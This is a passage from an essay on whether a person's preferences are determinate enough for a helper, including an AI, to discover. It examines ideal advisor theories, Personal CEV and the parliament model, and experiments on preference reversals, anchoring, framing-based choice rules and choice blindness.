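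If Smith were right, it wouldn't matter which ideal version of Lonnie we consulted, because all of them would give the same advice. Part of his evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, but this gives little support to a claim about every possible rational mind. Railton doesn't make that claim, and sees no need to assume that everyone has the same basic interests. A helper needs only the weaker claim that the ideal versions of a single person would agree.

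### The same facts shown in different ways

David Velleman (1988) objected to Brandt's theory that people can represent the same facts vividly in many ways, and may react differently to each. The objection applies to all these theories. Suppose Clara is thinking of becoming a surgeon. One film shows her an operation in close-up, with a lot of blood. Another follows the patient home, where he picks up his daughter for the first time in a year. Both films are accurate and vivid. If the first puts Clara off and the second inspires her, she may have no single reaction to the facts.

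Even if we show Clara both films, someone still has to decide how long each should last and which comes first. Adding more films doesn't avoid this, because there is no neutral proportion of footage of blood to footage of daughters. Clara can't consider the bare facts instead, because she always has to think of them in some words or pictures.

A better reply is to look for desires that a person would have under every fair presentation of the facts. Lonnie would probably want clear fluids whether he learned the facts from a chart of his blood salts, a film of a man fainting, or a doctor's lecture. Clara may have no such desire about surgery, in which case the facts don't determine her volition on it.

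### The order of learning

Even if there were one right way to present each fact, the order in which someone learns the facts could matter. Vera is choosing between climbing and sailing as a hobby. On a scale from 0 to 10, her desire to sail is 5 and her desire to climb is 4. She has two things left to learn about climbing. A weekend on the rocks would show her how enjoyable it is, which would add 4 to her desire to climb. A day with a mountain rescue team would show her the danger, which would halve whatever desire to climb she had by then.

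| Order of learning | At the start | After one lesson | After both | What she then wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment, then danger | 4 | 8 | 4 | Sailing |
| Danger, then enjoyment | 4 | 2 | 6 | Climbing |

Vera knows the same things in both cases and has made no mistake in either. Yet she ends up wanting different hobbies.

Brandt's patient goes over the facts repeatedly, so perhaps repetition would help Vera. If she starts with the danger and keeps alternating, her desire to climb goes from 4 to 2, 6, 3, 7, 3.5 and 7.5, and gets closer and closer to switching between 4 and 8. If she starts with the enjoyment, it switches between 8 and 4 from the beginning. So after enough rounds, her desire depends on which lesson came last, regardless of which came first. She wants to climb after each reminder of the enjoyment and to sail after each reminder of the danger.

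We could ask Vera-Plus to think about both facts at once, which removes the order. But the two lessons don't determine how the facts combine. Averaging 4 and 8 would favour climbing, while a more cautious rule would favour sailing.

The order of the lessons matters only when they interact and the options are close enough for the difference to change the result. If the danger had taken 2 off Vera's desire instead of halving it, she would have reached 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 in either order. Even with the halving, if her desire to sail had been only 2, she would have preferred climbing in both orders and after any number of reminders.

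Railton saw that his theory depends on this. He points out that we are fairly confident about the effects of small changes, such as what Lonnie would want if he learned what milk would do to him. We could get from Lonnie to Lonnie-Plus by a long series of small changes, provided that their order doesn't matter in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". He also notes that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires. If a complete set of beliefs fixed a person's desires, the order of learning couldn't matter, because every order would end with the same beliefs.

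Vera's case shows that this need not be so. Whether real people are like her is a question for psychology. People with similar beliefs often have similar desires, but this is weak evidence that real people are unlike Vera, since two people may share both because they grew up in the same town and learned things in much the same order.

Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish between idealising a person and extrapolating them. An idealised person has certain ideal characteristics, such as complete knowledge. An extrapolated person is whoever the original would become by going through certain changes. Extrapolating Vera means making those changes in some order, and the result can depend on that order. Idealising her doesn't require an order, but at least two possible Veras know everything about climbing, and "fully informed" describes both.

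### Whether one adviser can know every life

Lonnie-Plus only has to compare two drinks. Advising someone about a whole life is harder, because the adviser needs to know what each life would be like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) argues that this requirement makes the approach "unworkable".

His argument has two premises. Some lives can be evaluated only by experiencing them, and experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose Elin could spend her whole life on a small island or move to a city. Part of the experience of island life would be never having known anything else. If her adviser tries the city first, she will then experience the island as someone who misses the theatre. If she tries the island first, she will arrive in the city with a lifetime of habits that Elin would not have if she moved there at 18.

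Living the lives in series therefore gives the adviser a distorted idea of some of them. Sobel considers erasing her memory after each life and giving all the memories back at the end. But remembering a quiet life on the island alongside a thousand others may be nothing like having lived it. The adviser might also go mad when the memories return. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Elin to speak for her would go mad.

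Rosati makes a related argument, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her paper. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy to imagine, because eating one doesn't change your taste for the other. But someone who could become either very attentive to other people's feelings or stubbornly blind to them is choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to adapt so completely to each that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that this proves only that such an adviser is very difficult to imagine, not that she is impossible.

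One reply to Sobel's argument is that the adviser doesn't need the experience. The pseudonymous writer Gwern reports in *Against utilitarianism* that Anton Tupa took this line in a 2006 thesis. Tupa couldn't see how knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense". A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* called Eliezer, evidently Yudkowsky, adds that having lived a life can make someone a worse judge of it. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want this to count as a reason to give him heroin. In working out his volition, he would judge possible experiences by his current values.

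The heroin example shows that experience doesn't always make someone a good judge, but not that people can judge well without it. Current values are also a poor guide when someone has had little chance to form them. If Elin has never heard music, her present values may give almost no help in deciding whether she should live near a concert hall.

Gwern's own reply is that Sobel requires the adviser never to make a mistake, and that any ethical theory would fail that test because somebody can always invent a case its followers couldn't judge correctly. Stephen Campbell, in another 2006 thesis, describes an adviser who compares lives two at a time and uses a points system to deal with ties and cycles. Campbell accepts that the ranking would be a little imprecise, as people's comparisons of ice cream flavours are.

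A commenter on Gwern's summary argues that we seem able to compare lives, since a day Alice spends reading a good book is better than a day Bob spends being beaten up by angry baboons. Someone replies that we can also tell whether some computer programs will ever stop, although Alan Turing proved that no general method works for all programs. Both commenters are right. The example shows that many comparisons have answers, which is often all a helper needs, but it doesn't show that every pair of lives can be ranked. Another commenter suggests that two lives may be incomparable when some informed selves recommend one and some recommend the other.

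Allowing mistakes helps an adviser who is trying to find out which life Elin would prefer only if something determines her preference, since otherwise there is nothing to be mistaken about. Sobel gives a reason to think that nothing may sometimes determine it. As Murphy (1999) quotes him, the limitations that the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Elin may love the island partly because she can't be everywhere at once, and it is hard to say what she would love without that limit.

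### Why listen to someone so different?

Rosati also asks why the real Elin should care what Elin-Plus advises, even if we solve these problems and the advice is clear. Rosati thinks a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and a fully informed adviser may care about different things.

Norlin illustrates this with the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To know how much this hurts them, her adviser must be able to empathise with them. But the woman herself may have no empathy, and so may not care what her empathetic adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of him would like it.

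The pie isn't a fair comparison, because an adviser who knew that the man hates chocolate would tell him to order something else. The blunt friend is a harder case, since her adviser may want her to be kinder, and not only because her friends might leave her. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisers wanted. Railton expects that if you became vividly convinced that your informed self would not want you to want something, you would feel this as a reason against acting on the desire. He accepts that neither logic nor reason requires this reaction, and treats it as a fact about human psychology, though the blunt friend might be an exception.

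Beaulieu, in the 1997 thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals. If the blunt friend would like to be a kinder person, her adviser's empathy develops a motive she already has. This is a good reply for people who have the relevant ideal, as Fred did when he wished to be free of hatred, but it doesn't help with someone who is content to be blunt.

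Zhuang recently framed a similar objection as a trilemma. David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, though it has only boring news. He doesn't know there is a music festival near his apartment. Would David-Plus, his fully informed self, want him to go to the festival?

- If we can't know, then what is good for David depends on an unexplained personal desire, and the theory has gone in a circle.
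- If we know because David already loves music, then his good depends on his present state of mind. The theory then also fails people who have never heard music but would love it.
- If we know because David-Plus would love music, this gives the real David no reason to go, since he may feel nothing when he hears it.

The first two seem answerable. There can be a fact about what David-Plus would want even if nobody knows it. And Railton claimed only that David's good is independent of his opinions about it, not that it is independent of his mind. As for the third, David-Plus would know whether David would be bored, and if David would be bored all evening, David-Plus has no obvious reason to send him.

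But suppose that David would be bored for a year of concerts and then love music for the rest of his life. David-Plus might think the year worthwhile, but the present David, who wants to listen to the radio, might not. Zhuang is right that David's future love of music doesn't by itself give him a reason to go now. The same problem affects volitions at a long distance from a person, which that person can't yet understand.

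Norlin suggests a compromise in which the adviser knows everything that the real person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. She would be less of a stranger to that person, and Rosati might accept her, since Rosati herself relies on ordinary good conditions in which people are calm and have the available information. But someone must then decide what a person is capable of knowing. The blunt friend, for example, can't empathise today, but perhaps she could after two years of practice.

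### Why idealise at all?

Loeb traces full-information theories to two intuitions. One is that a person's good must have some connection with what motivates them. The other is that people's motives are better when they know the facts. In a 2005 paper, David Enoch asked why someone who accepts the first intuition should also accept the second.

His example is a watch. We make sure a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading made it that time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to check the battery. Likewise, if Lonnie's wanting milk makes milk good for him, his craving can't be wrong and nobody needs to consult Lonnie-Plus. And if we consult Lonnie-Plus because he is better at detecting what is good for Lonnie, something other than wanting seems to make it good.

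One answer is that theories without idealisation are unattractive. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post about moral relativism, argues that if having an attitude made it right for you, there would be no point in reflecting and no possibility of progress. The same would be true of Lonnie's wants. But Enoch can agree that this is unattractive and still ask what justifies adding idealisation to a theory based on wants.

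Sobel had attacked full-information theories himself, but he later argued that someone whose theory is based on wants can accept a reason for idealising. The simplest such reason is that wants are about things. Lonnie wants the milk he imagines, which would settle his stomach, but no such milk exists. If he knows what real milk will do, his want is at least about the drink he would get. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch replied that the problem remains, and again asked why these philosophers privilege some of our responses over others.

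The simple reason seems enough to justify correcting Lonnie's beliefs about his options, but it is less clear that it justifies the rest of the idealisation. Giving him an unlimited imagination or a perfectly coherent set of desires would change more than his beliefs about what is in the glass, and might replace some of the desires that were supposed to make things good for him.

Railton has another way out. He thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them. Lonnie-Plus wants them because he knows those facts. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. An ideally informed physicist might judge that an event has a probability of one in five, but that probability comes from the laws of physics, not from the physicist's judgement. On this view, Lonnie-Plus really is like a watch. A commenter on *Against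 utilitarianism* suggests that we could eventually "kick away the ladder" and directly study what people respond to, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy.

In practice, a doctor would treat Lonnie this way. But this doesn't explain why these facts, out of all the facts about Lonnie, count as his interests. If the reason is that Lonnie-Plus would respond to them, Enoch can again ask why that response matters. If there is some other reason, then that reason guides the helper, rather than what anybody wants.

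### Sobel's objections and one person's CEV

CEV also asks what people would want if they knew more, so Muehlhauser and Williamson examine whether Sobel's objections apply to it. They consider extrapolating a single person, which they call Personal CEV, and find that all the objections are at least relevant.

The objection that matters most for uniqueness is that there are "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over time, so there is an ideal Elin for today, another for next year, and so on, and they may disagree. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their views requires a way to weigh one Elin's preferences against another's. A defender of the account could avoid this problem by showing that all the ideal Elins agree.

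The objections about memory apply if extrapolation requires living many lives. Sobel's last objection is that an ideal self used to perfection might think the real person would be better off dead, just as we might think we would be better off dead if we had a terrible brain injury. This judgement might reflect only how much worse the real person's life is than the ideal self's, not how good or bad it is in itself.

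Muehlhauser and Williamson reply with the idea of a parliament, which they take from Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of Elin, starting from different times and developing along different paths. Some of them would form a parliament that votes and makes trades. This gives the voices a way to reach a single decision, and no member has to live several lives with amnesia in between. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the parliament doesn't clearly solve the last problem. They also note that no member could compare her life with all the others, that the simulated Elins might have moral claims of their own, and that choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad" if most possible lives would drive her insane.

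Selecting the members is a problem even if they are all sane. Suppose Vera's parliament has five seats, and three go to versions of her who learned about the danger of climbing last. Sailing wins three votes to two. If one of those three seats goes instead to a version who learned about the enjoyment last, climbing wins three votes to two. Nothing about Vera settles how many seats each group should have. One commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* also asks why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when few people would accept voting as the final answer to conflicts between people.

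Muehlhauser and Williamson's main defence is that Personal CEV has a more modest purpose than an ideal adviser theory. Philosophers such as Railton want to say what a person's good is, so they need a clear answer in every case. Personal CEV is only meant to help an AI find out with reasonable accuracy what is valuable to someone, so it is fair to tolerate errors. But an estimate can only be accurate if there is something to estimate. If Vera's two informed selves have equal claims, the parliament's vote isn't an estimate of which hobby she really wants.

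Yudkowsky is less troubled by the number of voices. In his comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he says that CEV was always meant to evaluate a spread of possibilities, and he thinks the parliament is the best model yet. He suspects that the objection about being better off dead depends on the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to our current position, with losses typically weighing 2 to 2.5 times as much as gains. This habit produces inconsistent preferences, so a procedure for working out someone's volition would have to correct it anyway. After that correction, an ordinary human life would not count as an enormous loss. Another commenter thinks that an ideal self horrified by the real person's condition should recommend improving it, since whatever produced the ideal self could presumably be done for the real person too.

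### Choosing an ideal self

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that idealisation may leave people with a choice among many ideal selves. We could give someone more facts, more time, a calmer temper, a better imagination or wiser friends, in different amounts and orders. Each procedure might produce a person with different values, and we can't work out which of them to follow from the word "ideal" alone.

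Letting the real person decide which procedure to trust would work in some cases. Vera might say that she would rather hear about danger last, because she knows she gets carried away. That would settle her case and give her some authority over the result. But most people have no opinion about most such questions, and their opinions may depend on how somebody describes the procedures. Asking Vera's ideal selves instead would be circular, like asking the improved Fred how to improve him, because she would first have to choose which selves to ask.

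If neither her present opinions nor her ideal selves can settle the matter, Vera may have to choose. Her choice would then help create her volition, much as Sergio could create one by adopting a policy about David. A helper who claimed to know her volition beforehand would be making the choice for her.

None of this affects Lonnie's drink, because it is hard to think of a sensible procedure that would produce a Lonnie-Plus who recommends milk. But suppose Lonnie is so unhappy that he wonders whether to give up travelling and go home for good. Ideal versions of him who learned different things first might disagree about that. Until he decides which of them to trust, his friends can't justify booking him a flight home by saying that he really wants to go.

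## Bets and arbitrary numbers: preferences that change with the question

It isn't very surprising if Lonnie's ideal selves disagree about a decision as big as going home for good. But psychologists have found in experiments that people also give conflicting answers to much simpler questions, such as which of two bets they would rather play. The participants mostly know the relevant facts, so a helper can't resolve the conflict just by correcting their beliefs.

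### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

- The likely bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average. The likely bet is worth 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot is worth 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

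In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who would rather play the likely bet should want more money for that ticket. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet. Psychologists and economists call this preference reversal.

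In 42.5% of cases, a student chose the likely bet but priced the long shot higher, while the opposite mismatch occurred in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that random mistakes alone couldn't produce such a lopsided pattern. The students also weren't indifferent between the bets, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices agreed with their choices.

The proposed explanation is that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. The likely bet needs almost no adjustment, but the long shot needs a lot, and the students overpriced such bets by an average of $3.56. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the chances directly.

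A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this. The size of the possible losses affected only which bet people chose, while the size of the possible winnings affected only their prices. This time people named the most they would pay for a bet, which reduced overpricing and reversals. Still, 46 of 66 people made the predicted reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one.

In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. After a student named a selling price, the wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise he played it. His price affected only whether he sold, not how much he received, so he did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to him. The experimenter explained this at length and let everyone reconsider each answer twice. Even so, six students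 reversed every time they had chosen the likely bet, and five did so some of the time.

The experimenter then tried to talk these 11 students out of it. Like Maria with her holiday tickets, they could lose by trading. A student who prices the long shot at 7 points and the likely bet at 4, but would rather play the likely bet, should be willing to buy the long shot for 7, swap it for the likely bet, and sell that for 4, losing 3 points. Six students changed some of their answers after a little persuasion, and three more changed theirs after hearing about this money pump. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

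Since nine of the 11 gave way, most of them may have regarded the conflict as a mistake. But the experimenter pressed them harder and harder, and people can give in to pressure without discovering what they wanted all along.

### Priya's two answers

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, in case students in a laboratory don't take gambling seriously. They reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973) that the casino's customers reversed their preferences too.

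The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to show that the effect had no relevance to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they paid some people according to their decisions and changed other features of the method that might have caused the reversals. The effect persisted despite these changes (Collins and James, 2015).

In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out what causes most of the reversals. Suppose Priya chooses the likely bet over the long shot, but prices the likely bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. We can then ask her to choose between each bet and $5 for certain. If she takes the long shot over $5, and $5 over the likely bet, her choices form a cycle like the one in Maria's holiday preferences. But if she takes $5 over the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot, and her choices may be consistent.

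Only about a tenth of the reversals involved a cycle. About two-thirds came entirely from overpricing the long shot. Tversky and his colleagues suggested that people setting a price give extra weight to the amounts of money in the bet because a price is also an amount of money.

Most people who reverse their preferences make choices that are consistent with each other. But their prices rank the bets differently, so a helper has to decide which ranking to use. A helper who calls the $7 price a mistake is treating the choices as the standard, and Priya might object that she meant the price.

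Sometimes the helper's task shows which answer to use. If a friend has to pick one of the two bets for Priya, her choice between them is the better guide because it answers the same question. But suppose the friend is holding her ticket for the long shot and a stranger offers $5 for it. The friend should refuse according to the price Priya set, but accept according to her choice of $5 over the long shot. Both answers apply to this exchange, and Priya has made no mistake about the odds.

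### Bidding with a social security number

Priya's conflicting answers at least come from features of the bets. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment in which people's answers depended on a number unrelated to what they were buying.

Fifty-five business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked at six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student converted the last two digits of their social security number, an ID number assigned by the US government, into a price in dollars. They said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Their answers could commit them to actually buying one of the products. The table shows the average bids for five groups of students, ordered from the lowest digits to the highest.

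| Digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine | Design book | Chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 | $12.82 | $9.55 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 | $16.18 | $10.64 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 | $15.82 | $12.45 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 | $19.27 | $13.27 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 | $30.00 | $20.64 |

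The students with the highest digits bid more than three times as much for the keyboard as those with the lowest. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people's answers shift towards an irrelevant number, the anchor. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the average one.

This is why Ariely and colleagues call the result coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact one. Suppose a student would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one, and her digits are 25. Her range doesn't determine whether she should buy the average wine for $25, but she has to answer, and she says yes. She will then pay at least $25 for the rare wine, because it is better. Her later answers are consistent with each other because she makes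 them fit her first one, and an economist who saw only the later answers would think she had exact prices in mind from the start.

### Pricing an unpleasant noise

The students might not have known how much they would enjoy a new keyboard, so Ariely and colleagues turned to an experience that people could sample in full before pricing it. They played 132 people a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. They asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and mentioned no price to the rest. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the scream for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, giving three answers for each length.

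People who had started with 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average to hear a noise, and those who had started with 10 cents wanted 40. Everybody sensibly wanted more for longer sounds. The difference between the groups did not noticeably shrink over nine rounds, although people heard the noise again each time the payment was enough for them.

In a later version with longer sounds, 90 students used the first three digits of their social security number as a price. Those with high digits wanted $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for those with low digits. They then ranked the noise among ten everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or dropping an ice cream, and the digits had no detectable effect on its rank. So the number seems to have changed how people converted annoyance into money, not how annoying they found the noise.

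This makes the result less alarming for a helper, but it is also puzzling, because money is useful for what it buys. If a student knows whether she would rather have the keyboard or two $20 restaurant dinners, she can work out whether the keyboard is worth $40 to her. So either she doesn't know, in which case some of her preferences between goods are as unsettled as her prices, or she knows and doesn't think of it when she bids. The stable rankings in the experiment were between similar products, two wines or two computer accessories, so we can't tell from them which is true.

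*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, also by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, makes a stronger claim. It reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. If so, the arbitrariness extends beyond the amount of money, because a person who can't tell whether an experience is good or bad also can't rank it against doing nothing.

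### Smaller effects

Later studies have mostly found less anchoring than this. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used the same procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries.

Maniadis, Tufano and List also tried to replicate the original study and concluded that they had failed. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. This is possible because a small study's estimate can be too imprecise to distinguish a large effect from none.

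*Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis by Maniadis and co-authors, covers 53 studies of the prices people are willing to pay or accept. It found that anchors had a moderate effect on these prices, smaller than the early studies reported, and that random anchors had a weaker effect than others. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a broader meta-analysis, found a large effect overall, but a reduced effect or none when the anchors were random numbers or when people had incentives to answer well. In the pricing studies, incentives made no discernible difference.

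Social security digits are random anchors, so both reviews suggest that the threefold difference in keyboard bids overstates the usual effect. If acceptable prices form a range, it is probably narrower than $16 to $56. But even a moderate effect would be hard to reconcile with the view that each person has an exact price for everything.

### Constructed or discovered?

In a 1995 paper, *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argued from such experiments that people often form a preference when asked for one, instead of recalling one they already had. The method they use depends on the question. They think about money when asked for a price, and about the odds when asked to choose between two bets.

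If he is right about the keyboard, nothing about the student determines an exact price before she hears the question. Once she has answered, she has a price, but a different opening question would have given her a different one. After that, her answers may be consistent and even lasting. In another experiment with unpleasant noises, Ariely and colleagues gave people three anchors in a row and found that the first still influenced the final price more than the most recent one did. So a helper who looked only for contradictions and changes of mind would conclude that the student's volition was well defined, and would miss that her social security number helped create it.

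Extrapolating the student's volition doesn't obviously solve the problem. Fred knows what to ask for once his friend tells him where the diamond is. But if someone tells the student that her digits affected her bid, she learns that she might have bid less with lower digits, but not which bid would have been right. Her ideal adviser could try to work out how much pleasure she would get from the keyboard and from everything else the money might buy. That might produce a figure, but a helper who acted on it would be giving her what makes her happiest, which isn't always what she wants.

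Plott took the opposite view in 1996 with his discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they can act on them. When a task is new, they respond impulsively, and their behaviour becomes more consistent as they learn. On this view, Priya's price of $7 is a beginner's mistake, and her volition is definite, free of contradiction and lasting, but she hasn't discovered it yet.

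In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) tested how incentives, repetition and feedback affect reversals inside and outside markets. According to Collins and James, Grether and Cox made reversals less common.

But people can become more consistent without learning anything about themselves. Ariely and colleagues point out that bidders in Grether and Cox's experiments adjusted their bids to the market price, so some of them may have been copying one another. To see whether that could happen, they had groups of six to eight students bid on how much they would accept to hear the unpleasant noise. The three lowest bidders in each round heard it and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. Some groups had first considered hearing the noise for 10 cents and others for $1.

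Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the groups with different anchors didn't approach each other. For a 60-second sound, the average bid was 67 cents after the low anchor and $2.11 after the high one. If practice had been revealing a preference the students already had, the groups should have ended up near the same bid. Someone who saw only one group might have mistaken its convergence for that kind of discovery.

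Plott could reply that nine rounds of an artificial noise in 25 minutes isn't much practice. Most people have bought wine and chocolate many times, so he would expect roughly the weak anchoring that Fudenberg and colleagues found for ordinary goods. But people can't practice most of the decisions they most need help with, such as whether to have major surgery. Saying that a patient has a preference that many operations would reveal therefore makes little practical difference.

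The evidence fits a position between the two extremes better than it fits either one. People seem to have firm preferences between similar things and firm limits on what they will pay, but they construct many of the exact figures when someone asks. The student definitely wants the rare wine more than the average one and definitely doesn't want to pay $500 for it, but there may be no fact about whether she wants it at $30 until someone asks her.

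### Choices that no framing reverses

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed using only the consistent part of a person's preferences. Their rule ranks option *x* above option *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, no matter how the options are presented.

Suppose Tess's canteen serves soup, curry and salad, and she tends to pick whichever hot dish comes first on the menu.

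| On offer | Soup listed first | Curry listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Soup and curry | Soup | Curry |
| Soup and salad | Soup | Soup |
| Curry and salad | Curry | Curry |
| All three | Soup | Curry |

The rule ranks both soup and curry above salad, because Tess never takes salad when she could have either. It doesn't rank soup and curry against each other. A colleague fetching her lunch therefore knows not to bring salad, but doesn't know whether to bring soup or curry. Similarly, if a student would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one, a helper can safely buy it for her at $10 and pass it up at $70, but the rule doesn't determine whether to buy it at $40.

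A volition built this way can't contain a circular ranking. If the rule ranked soup above curry, curry above salad and salad above soup, Tess could never choose when offered all three, because whichever she picked, another would rank higher. She does choose one, so the ranking can't be circular.

The rule works even for Maria, who prefers the coast to the mountains, the mountains to the city and the city to the coast. Suppose she picks the coast when all three are available. The rule still ranks the coast above the mountains and the mountains above the city. But she has chosen the city over the coast once and the coast over the city once, so the rule doesn't rank those two. This breaks the cycle, though the ranking still isn't transitive. Her sister can book the coast, since nothing ranks above it.

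The drawback of this caution is that more gaps appear as the helper considers more ways of presenting the options. Suppose the canteen one day puts salad next to the till, and Tess grabs it in a hurry although soup and curry are both available. The rule then gives no ranking of the three dishes. Gaps can also appear over time. If the helper treats different days as different presentations, the remaining preferences will be ones that last, but there may be very few of them.

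Bernheim and Rangel accept that a helper may ignore a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options or failed to notice something. This sensibly rules out Fred's request for box A. But someone has to decide whether Tess's hurry was a failure of attention or a good reason to want something quick. We can't tell which from her choices, for much the same reason that we couldn't separate Nadia's wants from her beliefs by looking at hers.

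### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists, who study how people depart from perfect rationality, want to help people satisfy the preferences they would have without errors of reasoning, attention or self-control. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) object that this treats each person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, the agent has complete and consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist finds out what the person really wants by subtracting the distortions.

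They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent. Suppose Tess has unlimited attention, perfect self-control and complete knowledge of both hot dishes. When she reads "soup" at the top of the menu, she imagines it and starts to want it. She hasn't formed a false belief or reasoned badly, so there is no error to correct. A perfectly rational Tess might respond to the order of the menu exactly as the real one does, and rationality doesn't determine what she would want from a menu with no order.

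This seems right, and it is a problem for any theory in which better thinking would produce one complete set of preferences. If there is no inner agent, some questions about what Tess wants have no answer for a helper to find. There is also no good reason to call her inconsistent for wanting soup one day and curry the next, since the menus were different.

The problem is smaller for more modest corrections. Fred's friend only has to assume that Fred wants a diamond and is wrong about where it is, not that Fred has a rational agent inside him. Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule doesn't need an inner agent either, because it leaves options unranked where people's choices between them conflict. An inner agent becomes tempting when a helper wants to rank those options anyway by declaring one of the conflicting choices to be the real one.

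Sugden thinks economists should stop trying to satisfy purified preferences and instead give people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. The canteen could do this by keeping both hot dishes on the menu. Tess's colleague, however, can carry only one dish for Tess along with her own lunch, so she has to choose. The colleague could phone and ask, but if she says "soup or curry?", Tess will probably say soup.

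## Swapped choices and repeated questions: whether people recognise and repeat their own preferences

If Tess's colleague phones to ask what she wants for lunch, Tess will give an answer. If she says soup and really wants it, she should object when her colleague brings curry, and she should say soup again when asked the same question later. Psychologists have tested such expectations by secretly giving people the option they turned down, and by asking people the same question again days later.

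### Explaining a choice they didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen, except for three pairs, where the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other one. After receiving the photograph, participants had to explain their choice for some of the pairs.

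Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. In interviews afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and let anyone who then said they had been suspicious pick out the photographs they thought had been swapped. Even including these later reports, participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. Those who could take as long as they liked to choose noticed more swaps at the time, but never more than 27%, even when the two faces looked quite different.

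Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap judged both kinds equally detailed, emotional and confident. Some explanations given after a swap can't have been the real reason for the choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman was handed a photograph of a dark-haired woman and said they liked her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile.

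Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. When the researchers described such an experiment to participants who had just missed every swap, 84% said they would notice the swaps.

The same thing happens with jam and tea. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had people choose between two samples, then taste their choice again while explaining it. When the samples were secretly swapped before the second tasting, people noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when bitter grapefruit jam replaced cinnamon-apple.

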